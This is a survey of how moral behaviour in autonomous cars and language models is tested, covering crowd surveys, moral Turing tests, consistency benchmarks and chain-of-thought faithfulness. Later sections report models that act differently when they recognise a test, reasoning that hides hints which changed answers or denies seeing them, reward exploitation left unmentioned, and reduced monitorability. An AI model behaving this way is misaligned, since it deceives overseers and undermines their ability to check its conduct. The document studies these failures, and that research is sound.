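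Many researchers who run such studies make more modest claims for them. *How does the method change what we measure?* describes the studies as a way to inform the debate and show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, not as a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* mentions a "hybrid" method, in which researchers combine ordinary people's intuitions with experts' judgement.

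A hybrid method needs a way to settle conflicts between experts and the public. On age, for example, the German commission and the survey's users gave opposite answers. If the method always sided with one group, there would be no need to consult the other.

It would make more sense to examine the reasons behind a popular answer. Three quarters of the answers spared the young, perhaps because people think that a child has more years to lose. That reason would also favour a healthy woman of sixty over a dying man of thirty, which many people who gave it might not accept. Or perhaps they think that adults should protect children, which would favour a child over the woman but would not favour the man over her. The views that people still hold after examining their reasons in this way are more like principles than votes.

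### Asking ethicists

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built the medication-reminder system EthEl, still compared machines with humans, but only with ethicists. In their Ethical Turing Test, a machine and an ethicist each say which action is preferable in the same dilemma. The machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. In one trial they put 28 questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The ethicists agreed with the machine in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

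A panel of ethicists avoids some of the survey's problems. Ethicists are less likely to rank a criminal below a dog, and more likely to notice that a question leaves out something important. But a panel of five utilitarians would mark the same machine very differently from a panel of five Kantians, so whoever picks the panel settles a good part of the result beforehand. If the ethicists agree, as they might about reminding a patient to take an antibiotic, a high score shows only that the machine can handle easy questions.

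Ethicists can also explain their answers. Suppose a panel agrees that a care robot should report a missed dose only if the patient is in danger or has consented. A tester can then write this rule down and check the robot against it. The rule effectively replaces the panel as the standard, and an ethicist who later gives an answer that breaks it may be mistaken.

### Cars without morals

Some philosophers would stop talking about moral machines altogether. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that people already know how to deal with dangerous machines. A lift has a sensor that stops its doors from closing on people, and nobody thinks the lift needs moral reasoning. People also train therapy dogs to be safe and reliable around old people without expecting the dogs to think about ethics. If the purpose of a "moral" machine is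 to prevent harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins say, the subject is safety, and researchers should either call it that or explain what else they mean.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, agree that cars cannot make moral decisions, because they don't understand the numbers they process. But they think that safety in the ordinary sense doesn't cover discrimination. They imagine a coffee machine that has no coin slot and decides for itself whom to serve. An observer notices that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about old women and hasn't injured anyone, but it still discriminates, and its designers ought to change it.

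On this deflationary view, machine ethics is a set of limits that people impose on a machine's behaviour, not a kind of thinking inside it. In normal driving, a car can usually keep everyone safe, so the limits are simple, such as slowing down near cyclists. Evans and colleagues propose Ethical Valence Theory for situations where the car can't keep everyone safe.

Under this theory, everyone on or near the road has a claim to safety, and a person's claim is stronger if the car is likely to hurt them badly. A *valence* is an extra weight that designers give a person's claim based on things like vulnerability or age. A *profile* is the rule the car uses to choose when claims conflict. One profile favours the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at severe risk.

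The car estimates how badly each person would be hurt. For person *k* and action *a*, the expected harm is

*H*ₖ(*a*) = Σ *p* × *c*ₖ × |Δ*v*ₖ|

Here Δ*v*ₖ is the change in that person's velocity in a crash, *c*ₖ is a constant that reflects how easily a person in that position gets hurt, and *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. The formula adds up the results for all the outcomes.

Suppose a car with three passengers is driving along a narrow street when a woman steps out from between two parked vans, too close for the car to stop. It can brake in a straight line and hit her, or steer into one of the vans, which is empty. The constant is 3 for a pedestrian and 1 for a belted passenger (all figures in this example are invented).

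If the car brakes, the crash changes the woman's velocity by 30 km/h, so her expected harm is 3 × 30 = 90. Each passenger feels a jolt of 2 km/h, for a harm of 2. If the car steers into the van, each passenger's velocity changes by 40 km/h, for a harm of 40. The car also has a 10% chance of clipping the woman on the way, with the same force as if it had braked, so her expected harm is 0.1 × 90 = 9.

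| | Brake and hit the woman | Steer into the van |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 90 | 9 |
| Each of three passengers | 2 | 40 |
| Largest harm to anyone | 90 | 40 |
| Total harm | 96 | 129 |

Evans and colleagues describe a utilitarian profile that minimises the total. With equal valences, a car using it would brake and hit the woman. Another profile minimises the largest harm, provided that nobody else's harm exceeds a danger threshold. They base it on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that an inequality should benefit those who are worst off. With a threshold of, say, 50, a car using this profile would steer into the van. The profile also forbids the car from breaking the traffic code or endangering uninvolved people, so the car could not escape by driving along the pavement.

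The valences can also change the result, even when the street, the speeds and the likely injuries stay the same. If the designers give the woman's claim a weight of 1.5, the weighted total is 141 for braking and 133.5 for steering into the van, so the utilitarian profile now spares her. The result changes at a weight of about 1.4.

Setting that number is therefore most of the problem. Evans and colleagues want valences and profiles to follow common-sense morality, ideally informed by studies of what people find acceptable. They insist that a valence should reflect things like fairness and vulnerability, not popularity. But they also list age groups and genders among the possible criteria, which are close to what the Moral Machine measured. Vulnerability could also count twice, since *c*ₖ already includes it. So the theory is mostly a way to apply whichever standard people choose, rather than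 a standard of its own. Evans and colleagues more or less accept this, and say that programming a profile is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society.

### Whether the disagreement only moves

Someone has to choose the rule, the principle or the limit on harm, and people who disagree about the woman between the vans will also disagree about whether to minimise the total harm or the largest single harm. LaCroix makes this complaint about the unmanned aircraft that Dennis and colleagues programmed to pick the least unethical plan, since the design presupposes that someone already knows which plan that is. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who thought programming ethics into machines was pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to use.

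The complaint is fair for cases like the one with the vans, because choosing between two profiles is the same dispute in more general terms. But people who disagree about theories still agree about many cases. If the car had seen the woman a second earlier and could have stopped, both profiles would have required it to stop. Car B, which drives into people who are not near a crossing, fails under any profile that gives those people any weight.

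The theories also agree that some things should not matter. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examined how often 51,122 users of the Moral Machine had followed the principles of several ethical theories. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories did not distinguish between people on those grounds, though the users did. A tester could therefore require a car to ignore whether a pedestrian is rich or fat without first deciding which theory is right.

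It also helps to argue about a rule rather than about each crash. A legislature can debate a rule in advance, when nobody knows whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian, and can change it later if it turns out badly. People chose the speed limit and still argue about it, but a driver can't answer a speeding charge by proving that everyone else was speeding too. The limit is independent of human choices in the sense that it doesn't rise when people drive faster, whereas a car that matches human drivers would get worse if those drivers got worse.

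A single rate of harm leaves out who dies, though it looks like the easiest standard to agree on because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths. Suppose one model of car kills ten people in every billion kilometres, spread fairly evenly over everyone who uses the road. A second kills eight, but six of them are wheelchair users, because its software often fails to recognise a wheelchair. The second car is safer by the overall rate, so a regulator who would refuse to license it needs another rule about how evenly a car must spread its risks. Utilitarians and Rawls's followers will again disagree about how much extra risk to everyone else is acceptable for the sake of evenness. In this case, though, the manufacturer could avoid much of the argument by training the software to recognise wheelchairs.

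## What a pass in a behavioural test shows

Suppose the manufacturer does train its software to recognise wheelchairs, and the car then stops for a wheelchair in all fifty runs on a test track. How much this result shows depends on whether the testers measured the right thing and whether the car will also stop on streets they never tried. Testers can easily measure whether a car stops, but the moral quality of an answer is much harder to measure. Most of the recent evidence about it comes from language models, because researchers can put thousands of moral questions to them with little effort.

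### Ten pairs of answers

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of the original and comparative moral Turing tests. They tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Researchers asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For the test, two raters picked the best student answer for each act, while the researchers used GPT-4's first answer. GPT-4's answers had at first been much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. They also deleted phrases like "In my opinion" from both sets of answers.

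The judges were a representative sample of 299 American adults, 286 of whom were included in the analysis. They were not told that a machine had written any of the text, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they said which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. On average, GPT-4 won about three more of the ten pairs than the students for intelligence but only about one more for virtue, and the two tied for compassion.

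Then Aharoni and colleagues told the judges that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which. About 80% of the judges were right more than half the time, and about 71% of all guesses were right. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test, because the judges did not find it less moral than the human, but failed the original test, because they could usually tell which answers it had written. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because it seemed too good, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared.

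The study's own data only weakly support the explanation that the judges recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. The judges preferred GPT-4 by a wider margin on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention. If they recognised it by quality, they should have identified it more easily on the moral offences, but they did slightly worse there (about 70% right, against 73%). With only five acts of each kind, this doesn't prove much either way. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of the judges mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

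The test also left out most of what people need a moral adviser for. Few people need advice on whether armed robbery is wrong, and in the robbery pair the student and GPT-4 both condemned it. The student pointed to the robber's intentions and his hard-working victim, and GPT-4 to the victim's right to safety and the cycle of addiction. The judges were comparing two explanations of the same verdict, so their ratings don't show whether the student or GPT-4 would give the better verdict in a case where people are unsure.

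### Whether the judges saw moral quality

In November 2025 the journal that had published the experiment carried a reply whose title is its thesis, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). This is plausible, because even with the length limit GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters to the students' 324, and GPT-4 wrote in the even, formal style of a good textbook. Readers may take that style as a sign of a thoughtful author. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a related tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent, responsive text, whether or not the text is good evidence of one. They call it "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

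Aharoni and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They chose not to match the lengths exactly because people who use a chatbot see its answers at their natural length, and they noted that style and content are hard to separate when readers get the meaning from the words. An editor could help separate them by rewriting the students' reasons in GPT-4's prose and GPT-4's reasons in the students' prose. If the high ratings went to the students' reasons once they were in GPT-4's prose, the judges would have been rating the style rather than the reasons.

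*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports a later experiment that complicates the matter. The answers to its 60 scenarios came from 30 people and two older OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each answer was a yes or no with a justification. The 153 judges earned a small bonus for every author they identified correctly, and they were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. The questions, models and measures all differed from those in the GPT-4 experiment.

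In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, judges agreed with the newer model's answers more often than with people's. They also tended to assume that the answers they found acceptable came from humans, which makes it harder to argue that judges recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. The findings don't fit the reply about style neatly either. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected which author the judges suspected, but Garcia and colleagues found no direct link between those features and agreement. Style affected agreement indirectly, because judges agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. In the GPT-4 experiment, nearly all the judges believed they were reading human answers when they gave their ratings, so style could hardly have affected those ratings in this way.

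Other researchers have compared a model with an expert instead of undergraduates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equal in nuance. The researchers call this a pass in the comparative test. It is more impressive than a pass against undergraduates because a student's lack of effort can't explain it.

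A rating of "more morally correct" is an opinion about how an answer reads. A patient can find one doctor more convincing than another even when the less convincing doctor has the right diagnosis. To find out whether judges detect moral quality, researchers would have to give them some answers that are as well written as the rest but contain a serious moral mistake, and count how often the judges noticed.

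### Block's machine

Even a perfect judge would see only the cases in the test. Ned Block's look-up table is the extreme example of a machine that does well in a test for the wrong reason. An hour of typed conversation can contain only so many words, so it can go only a finite, though enormous, number of ways. Block imagined programmers who write down everything an interrogator might type first, and a sensible reply to each. For each reply they list everything the interrogator might type next, and so on until they have covered the whole hour of conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in this list and prints the next line. Block claimed only that this kind of inner structure isn't enough for intelligence, not that intelligence requires one particular kind.

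A table for moral choices could be much smaller. Suppose that twenty yes/no features describe any traffic situation, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether the person in the road is a child. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 scenarios. Programmers could store "brake" or "don't brake" for each in 128 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. If the twenty features were all that mattered and every entry were right, pedestrians would have no reason to fear the car, because the table would cover every situation it could meet. Someone could still deny that the car makes moral choices, on grounds that Kant or Aristotle might give, but they could not object that it might do something terrible in an untested situation.

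Block's table is complete by definition, but a real table would not be. A machine that stored answers only to the questions on the test would pass the test and be useless for any other question.

If an interrogator could choose among only a thousand sentences at each of ten turns, the look-up table would need 10³⁰ entries, far more than any computer could hold. A real machine that copes with long and unforeseen conversations must therefore use something other than pure look-up. So success across many situations rules out bad mechanisms that would need more memory than the machine has. It doesn't rule out Car B's rule, which is a single line of code and works in any number of situations near a crossing.

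### A million scenarios and one crossing

Testers can put a limit on how often a car's choices fail to match their standard, whichever standard they use, without trying every scenario. If the mismatch rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random tests turn up no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees 300 clean tests can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below 1%. In general, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This limit doesn't depend on how many situations are possible, and after 3,000 clean tests it is one in a thousand.

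But the limit holds only for the population from which the testers drew their cases. Suppose they build a track with one marked crossing and vary twenty features there, including the light, the rain, the colour of the dummy's coat and the dummy's speed. Car B passes 3,000 random tests, and the testers correctly conclude that it fails less than once in a thousand times on that track. Car B would pass even if they ran all 1,048,576 combinations, because every test takes place at a crossing. But it fails every time two hundred metres up the road, where there is no crossing.

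If one of the twenty features had been whether a crossing is nearby, half of the combinations would have been away from crossings. Ten random tests would then have missed the fault only about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). So the number of tests matters much less than whether somebody thought to include crossings in the list.

Testers can avoid relying on a list by sampling encounters from real streets. If 3% of pedestrians there cross away from the crossings, a hundred random encounters will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Rarer faults are harder to catch. A fault that appears in one encounter in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of going undetected in 3,000 random tests. The testers could then correctly report that the car fails less than once in a thousand encounters, but a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day would still fail about a hundred of them daily. The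 population can also change after the test, for example when the company starts selling the car in a country where people cross wherever they like. And some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less on a test stand, so even a large random sample of their test answers may be a poor guide to their answers in use.

### Performance and competence

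In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. They call their worry about tests of performance the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans explain this problem in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), writing that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

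This argument is more practical than the similar-sounding objection that a moral act needs the right reasons. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, gives the example of a model that decides who gets an organ transplant. It quotes the paper's claim that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". On this view, competence matters because nobody can test the model on every patient in advance. An engineer would want to read Car B's braking rule for the same reason.

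*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the ratings themselves differ. If people rate three lies 1, 2 and 3 for wrongness and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, though the model judges every lie more harshly than people do.

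People and models can also reach similar verdicts while interpreting the case differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and models judged whistleblowers. The models' ratings of moral character resembled people's, but the models differed from people in the motives they attributed to the whistleblower, such as duty or self-interest. A test of character ratings alone would have missed this difference, but asking more questions was enough to find it without looking inside the models.

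In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about tests that reward a model for predicting human verdicts. They compare such a model to one that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. That model would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and a perfect score would not show that it could do arithmetic. They also object that a typical test dilemma is only a few sentences long and nearly everything in it matters morally. The writer has already separated most of the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, which someone in real life would have to do before making a decision.

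Kilov and colleagues tested six models that were current in early 2025: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In the first of two experiments, the models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 dilemmas from earlier research by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would want to know. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The margins were modest. GPT-4o's largest lead, in identifying relevant features, amounts to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the human answers. Kilov and colleagues also warn that the models may have been trained on these published dilemmas, in which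 case some of the answers could be closer to lookups in Block's table than to reasoning.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. Like a test track with a crossing painted on it, the old dilemmas take away the part of the task where the machine might fail. When an old man refuses his medicine, a care robot will have to search a week of kitchen noise, deliveries and phone calls for the one time he mentioned that the tablets make him dizzy.

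### How many considerations a model can list

The MoReBench benchmark is also meant to score reasoning instead of verdicts. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, professional philosophers wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as naming everyone the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model judges whether it meets each criterion. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%, and the MoReBench paper concludes that their moral reasoning was limited.

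Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had to list everything relevant while the models had to write an essay, and a sensible essay leaves things out. So they gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' list in the model's list | Score for the model's essay |
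|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three frontier models identified between 83.6% and 89.0% of the considerations the philosophers had listed. This is good evidence that the low essay scores did not come from an inability to identify the relevant considerations.

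Capturing the philosophers' points is weaker evidence of good moral reasoning. In the table, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either small old models are already about as good at this part of moral reasoning as frontier ones, or the measure doesn't distinguish well between models. A longer list tends to capture more of anyone else's list, and a list of every possible consideration would capture all of it without showing any judgement about which ones matter. A further comparison used 11 larger models and the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add. The models listed more than twice as many points that the philosophers lacked as the philosophers listed that the models lacked. But a large share of the models' extra points concerned how to frame a dilemma or present an argument. On consequences, harms and benefits, the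 philosophers had slightly more extra points than the models (917 against 878).

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet it. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria, 44% of the total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average essay score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of that rise must be deserved, since a criterion that demands one particular phrasing penalises good answers. But higher scores are also unsurprising when one model makes the criteria less specific and another marks the essays. Zhu and Lazar's simpler point, that there were no human essays for comparison, is harder to answer. Without them, nobody knows whether 70% is a poor score or higher than a good philosopher would get.

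Lazar also co-wrote the paper with the buried details, and the two results are compatible. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can do well at writing lists and still fail in messier settings where it has to discern what matters. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Whether the choices fit any ranking

Researchers can check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, rather than comparing them with those of people or philosophers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for transitivity. If someone judges injury worse than betrayal and betrayal worse than sacrilege, transitivity requires them to judge injury worse than sacrilege. If they instead judge sacrilege worse than injury, their judgements form a circle, and no ranking of the three wrongs fits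 all three judgements. A model whose answers go in circles can't be choosing by weighing each wrong on a fixed scale, however well it explains each choice.

The researchers used short descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty, fairness and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to choose which violation was worse, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two violations in either order, which made 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off.

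In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Choosing by coin toss would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400 (7!/2²¹), so the choices were far from random. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking firmly, with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, 6 of them firmly.

The effect of order is more troubling. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs the other way round changed the ranking or how the choices failed to fit one. In one set, Grok put physical harm at the top of the list of wrongs, but second from the bottom when the order was reversed, although nothing of moral importance had changed. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the order of questions also influences people, and they leave open whether models that reason before answering would do better. Many people now use models with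 reasoning switched on, so the results may not describe those models well.

The researchers also averaged each model's choices across its 12 sets, as many studies do. For four of the five models, this gave neat, nearly identical rankings that resembled most people's, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

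| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury judged worse than betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal judged worse than sacrilege | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Injury judged worse than sacrilege | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set of answers, the model judges injury worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than injury. In the second set, it reverses all three judgements. The averages rank injury as worst, followed by betrayal and then sacrilege, but the model followed that ranking in neither set. A study that reported only the averages would make the model appear to have a sensible order of values, but a user who asks one question gets an answer from one of the sets.

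### Wider tests

When researchers use one language model to mark another, the marker would need the same competence that they are testing for. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem. Consistency tests avoid it by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after a change that should make no moral difference, so nobody has to decide whether each answer is right.

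Libert and colleagues built a broader test on the same idea. They put nine frontier models in charge of simulated tasks. In one task, a system that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak, and its instructions say to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spill. In another, the model has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers don't say which choice is correct. They ask for four things instead:

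- The choice should stay the same when only the wording changes.
- As the harm gets steadily worse, the model may change its mind at some point, but it should not go back and forth.
- The model should not choose one way in half of the runs and the other way in the rest.
- If everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, the model should take it.

Each model went through 10,500 runs, and no model met the conditions in all three tasks. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing the stakes changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. Doing well on one task did not predict doing well on another. This is probably the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that a pass in one setting will carry over to the next, although three tasks are too few to establish how general it is.

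Much simpler checks can also expose inconsistency. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which language models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A woman might be told no when she asks whether she should report her brother, and no again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about him, though each answer could sound wise on its own.

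A failure in such a test needs interpreting too. RIET Lab gave twelve frontier models a small benchmark on applying moral principles. The models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this came from the required output format and the way the task was framed, not from an inability to reason. Such failures can still matter in practice. A care robot that calls an ambulance only when someone phrases the request in a certain way can fail a patient even if it is able to reason correctly.

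These wider tests answer much of the objection that behaviour in a few cases is weak evidence. A tester could apply the same method to Car B by moving the dummy gradually away from the crossing and changing nothing else, and would soon find the point where the car stops braking. The tester would not need to see any code, but would have to make the easy moral judgement that distance from a crossing should make no difference. Whether a car should react differently to a child and an adult is a harder question, and a consistency test can't settle it.

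A system can also be consistent and still behave appallingly. A car that never brakes for anyone makes the same choice whatever the weather or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and it never hesitates. Libert and colleagues accept this, and describe their conditions as a minimum that any acceptable system must meet before anyone asks what its values are. That car would fail their fourth condition, because everyone on the street would want it to brake, but a car that brakes for everyone except people its owner dislikes would pass. Detecting the second car's fault takes an independent standard and a tester who thinks to check for it.

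People who think Block's table lacks something morally important will still think so after it passes a billion tests. A pedestrian's practical worry is that the next situation will be unlike any of those tests, and each well-chosen test does reduce that worry.

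## Whether the mechanism can be inspected

A tester would worry less about untried situations if she knew how a system makes its choices. The two care robots send the same message about an old man's missed tablets, one to protect him and the other to extend its service contract. To tell them apart, she could read their code, ask them for their reasons, or measure what happens inside them while they decide. If none of these methods works, she can't use the mechanism standard, even if it is right about what matters.

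### Reading the rules

If programmers wrote the second robot's decision as a rule, the tester can find the reference to the contract in the code. The code is better evidence than an explanation because the computer runs it. She can ignore any note in which a programmer claims that the rule protects patients, because the note has no effect on what the computer does.

Someone who can read the machine's rule still has to check where the rule gets its information. The rule might say "report if the risk to the patient is above 7", while another part of the software calculates that risk from the price of the contract. Even if the software calculates the risk from the right factors, the result depends on the accuracy of the sensors, and so does a formal proof about the machine's decisions.

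Many systems have no such rule to read. If the robot runs on a language model, its code mostly multiplies and adds billions of numbers set by training, and nothing in it mentions patients or contracts. Some researchers have a model translate its reasoning into a short program, then run it to get the answer. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that this guarantees that the reasoning produced the answer, but doesn't work for open-ended questions, which nobody can translate into a program. Most hard moral questions are open-ended. The program also doesn't show why the model wrote it rather than another.

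### Asking for reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. A benchmark such as MoReBench, which scores a model's written analysis, doesn't test this. Researchers usually test it by planting a factor themselves:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
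2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed the answer.
4. They read the reasoning. If it argues for C from the facts of the question and leaves out the professor, it is unfaithful.

Young traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They gave models hints, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging the answers in a pattern, and found that the hints influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which a model wrote that it had seen no hint, even though its answer followed one.

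In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen's team also found that when training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

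Young repeated the experiment with 498 exam questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged each of the five written hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second check counted any phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the remaining cases.

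| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
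| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two checks differ most in the case of the professor's opinion. The models probably often mentioned that opinion and then argued for the same answer as though they had reached it independently. Whether that is an honest explanation depends on how much a reader expects to learn from it.

The lowest figure, 35.5%, may also be too low. In a sixth condition, Young moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and 186 of 5,976 answers changed to match it. Some of those changes may have been chance variation between two answers. If chance produced a similar number of changes when the hint mentioned an earlier conversation, about 186 of the 650 changes in that condition had nothing to do with the hint, and the models acknowledged it in about half of the rest.

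Across all five hints, Claude Sonnet 4's figures for the 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, nearly double the earlier result. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the same model described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Reasoning models therefore seem to disclose such influences more often than older models, but there is no single rate a regulator could apply to a care robot.

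People who see only the final answer learn much less. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A family that gets a two-line message from a care robot likewise sees only the final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair if the reasoning reports some real steps and leaves out one influence. A woman who says she chose a restaurant for its fish may be telling the truth, even if she would not have gone there without a friend's recommendation. But for the second care robot, the contract is the one thing the family would want to know about, so an explanation that mentioned only the missed tablets would mislead them even if every word were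 true.

A planted hint can show that a model's explanation is incomplete, but a model that mentions every planted hint may still omit other factors that influenced its answer. The experiments also used exam questions rather than moral ones.

Reasoning that leaves out some of what influenced the answer can still help people detect misconduct if it often mentions misconduct. Researchers call this usefulness monitorability. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear a wider move to designs whose reasoning steps people can't read at all.

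### Measuring inside the network

The third approach examines the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, rather than what it writes. Each layer of the network produces a list of these numbers, called activations. One of the small models in the studies below has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 numbers for every piece of text. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept such as suffering.

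A simple method is to run the network on many texts about suffering and many about other wrongs, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) for the texts about suffering and (1, 5) for the others. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, −0.8). A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2 for suffering.

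So far this is only a correlation, because the network might register suffering and then ignore it. To test whether it affects decisions, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

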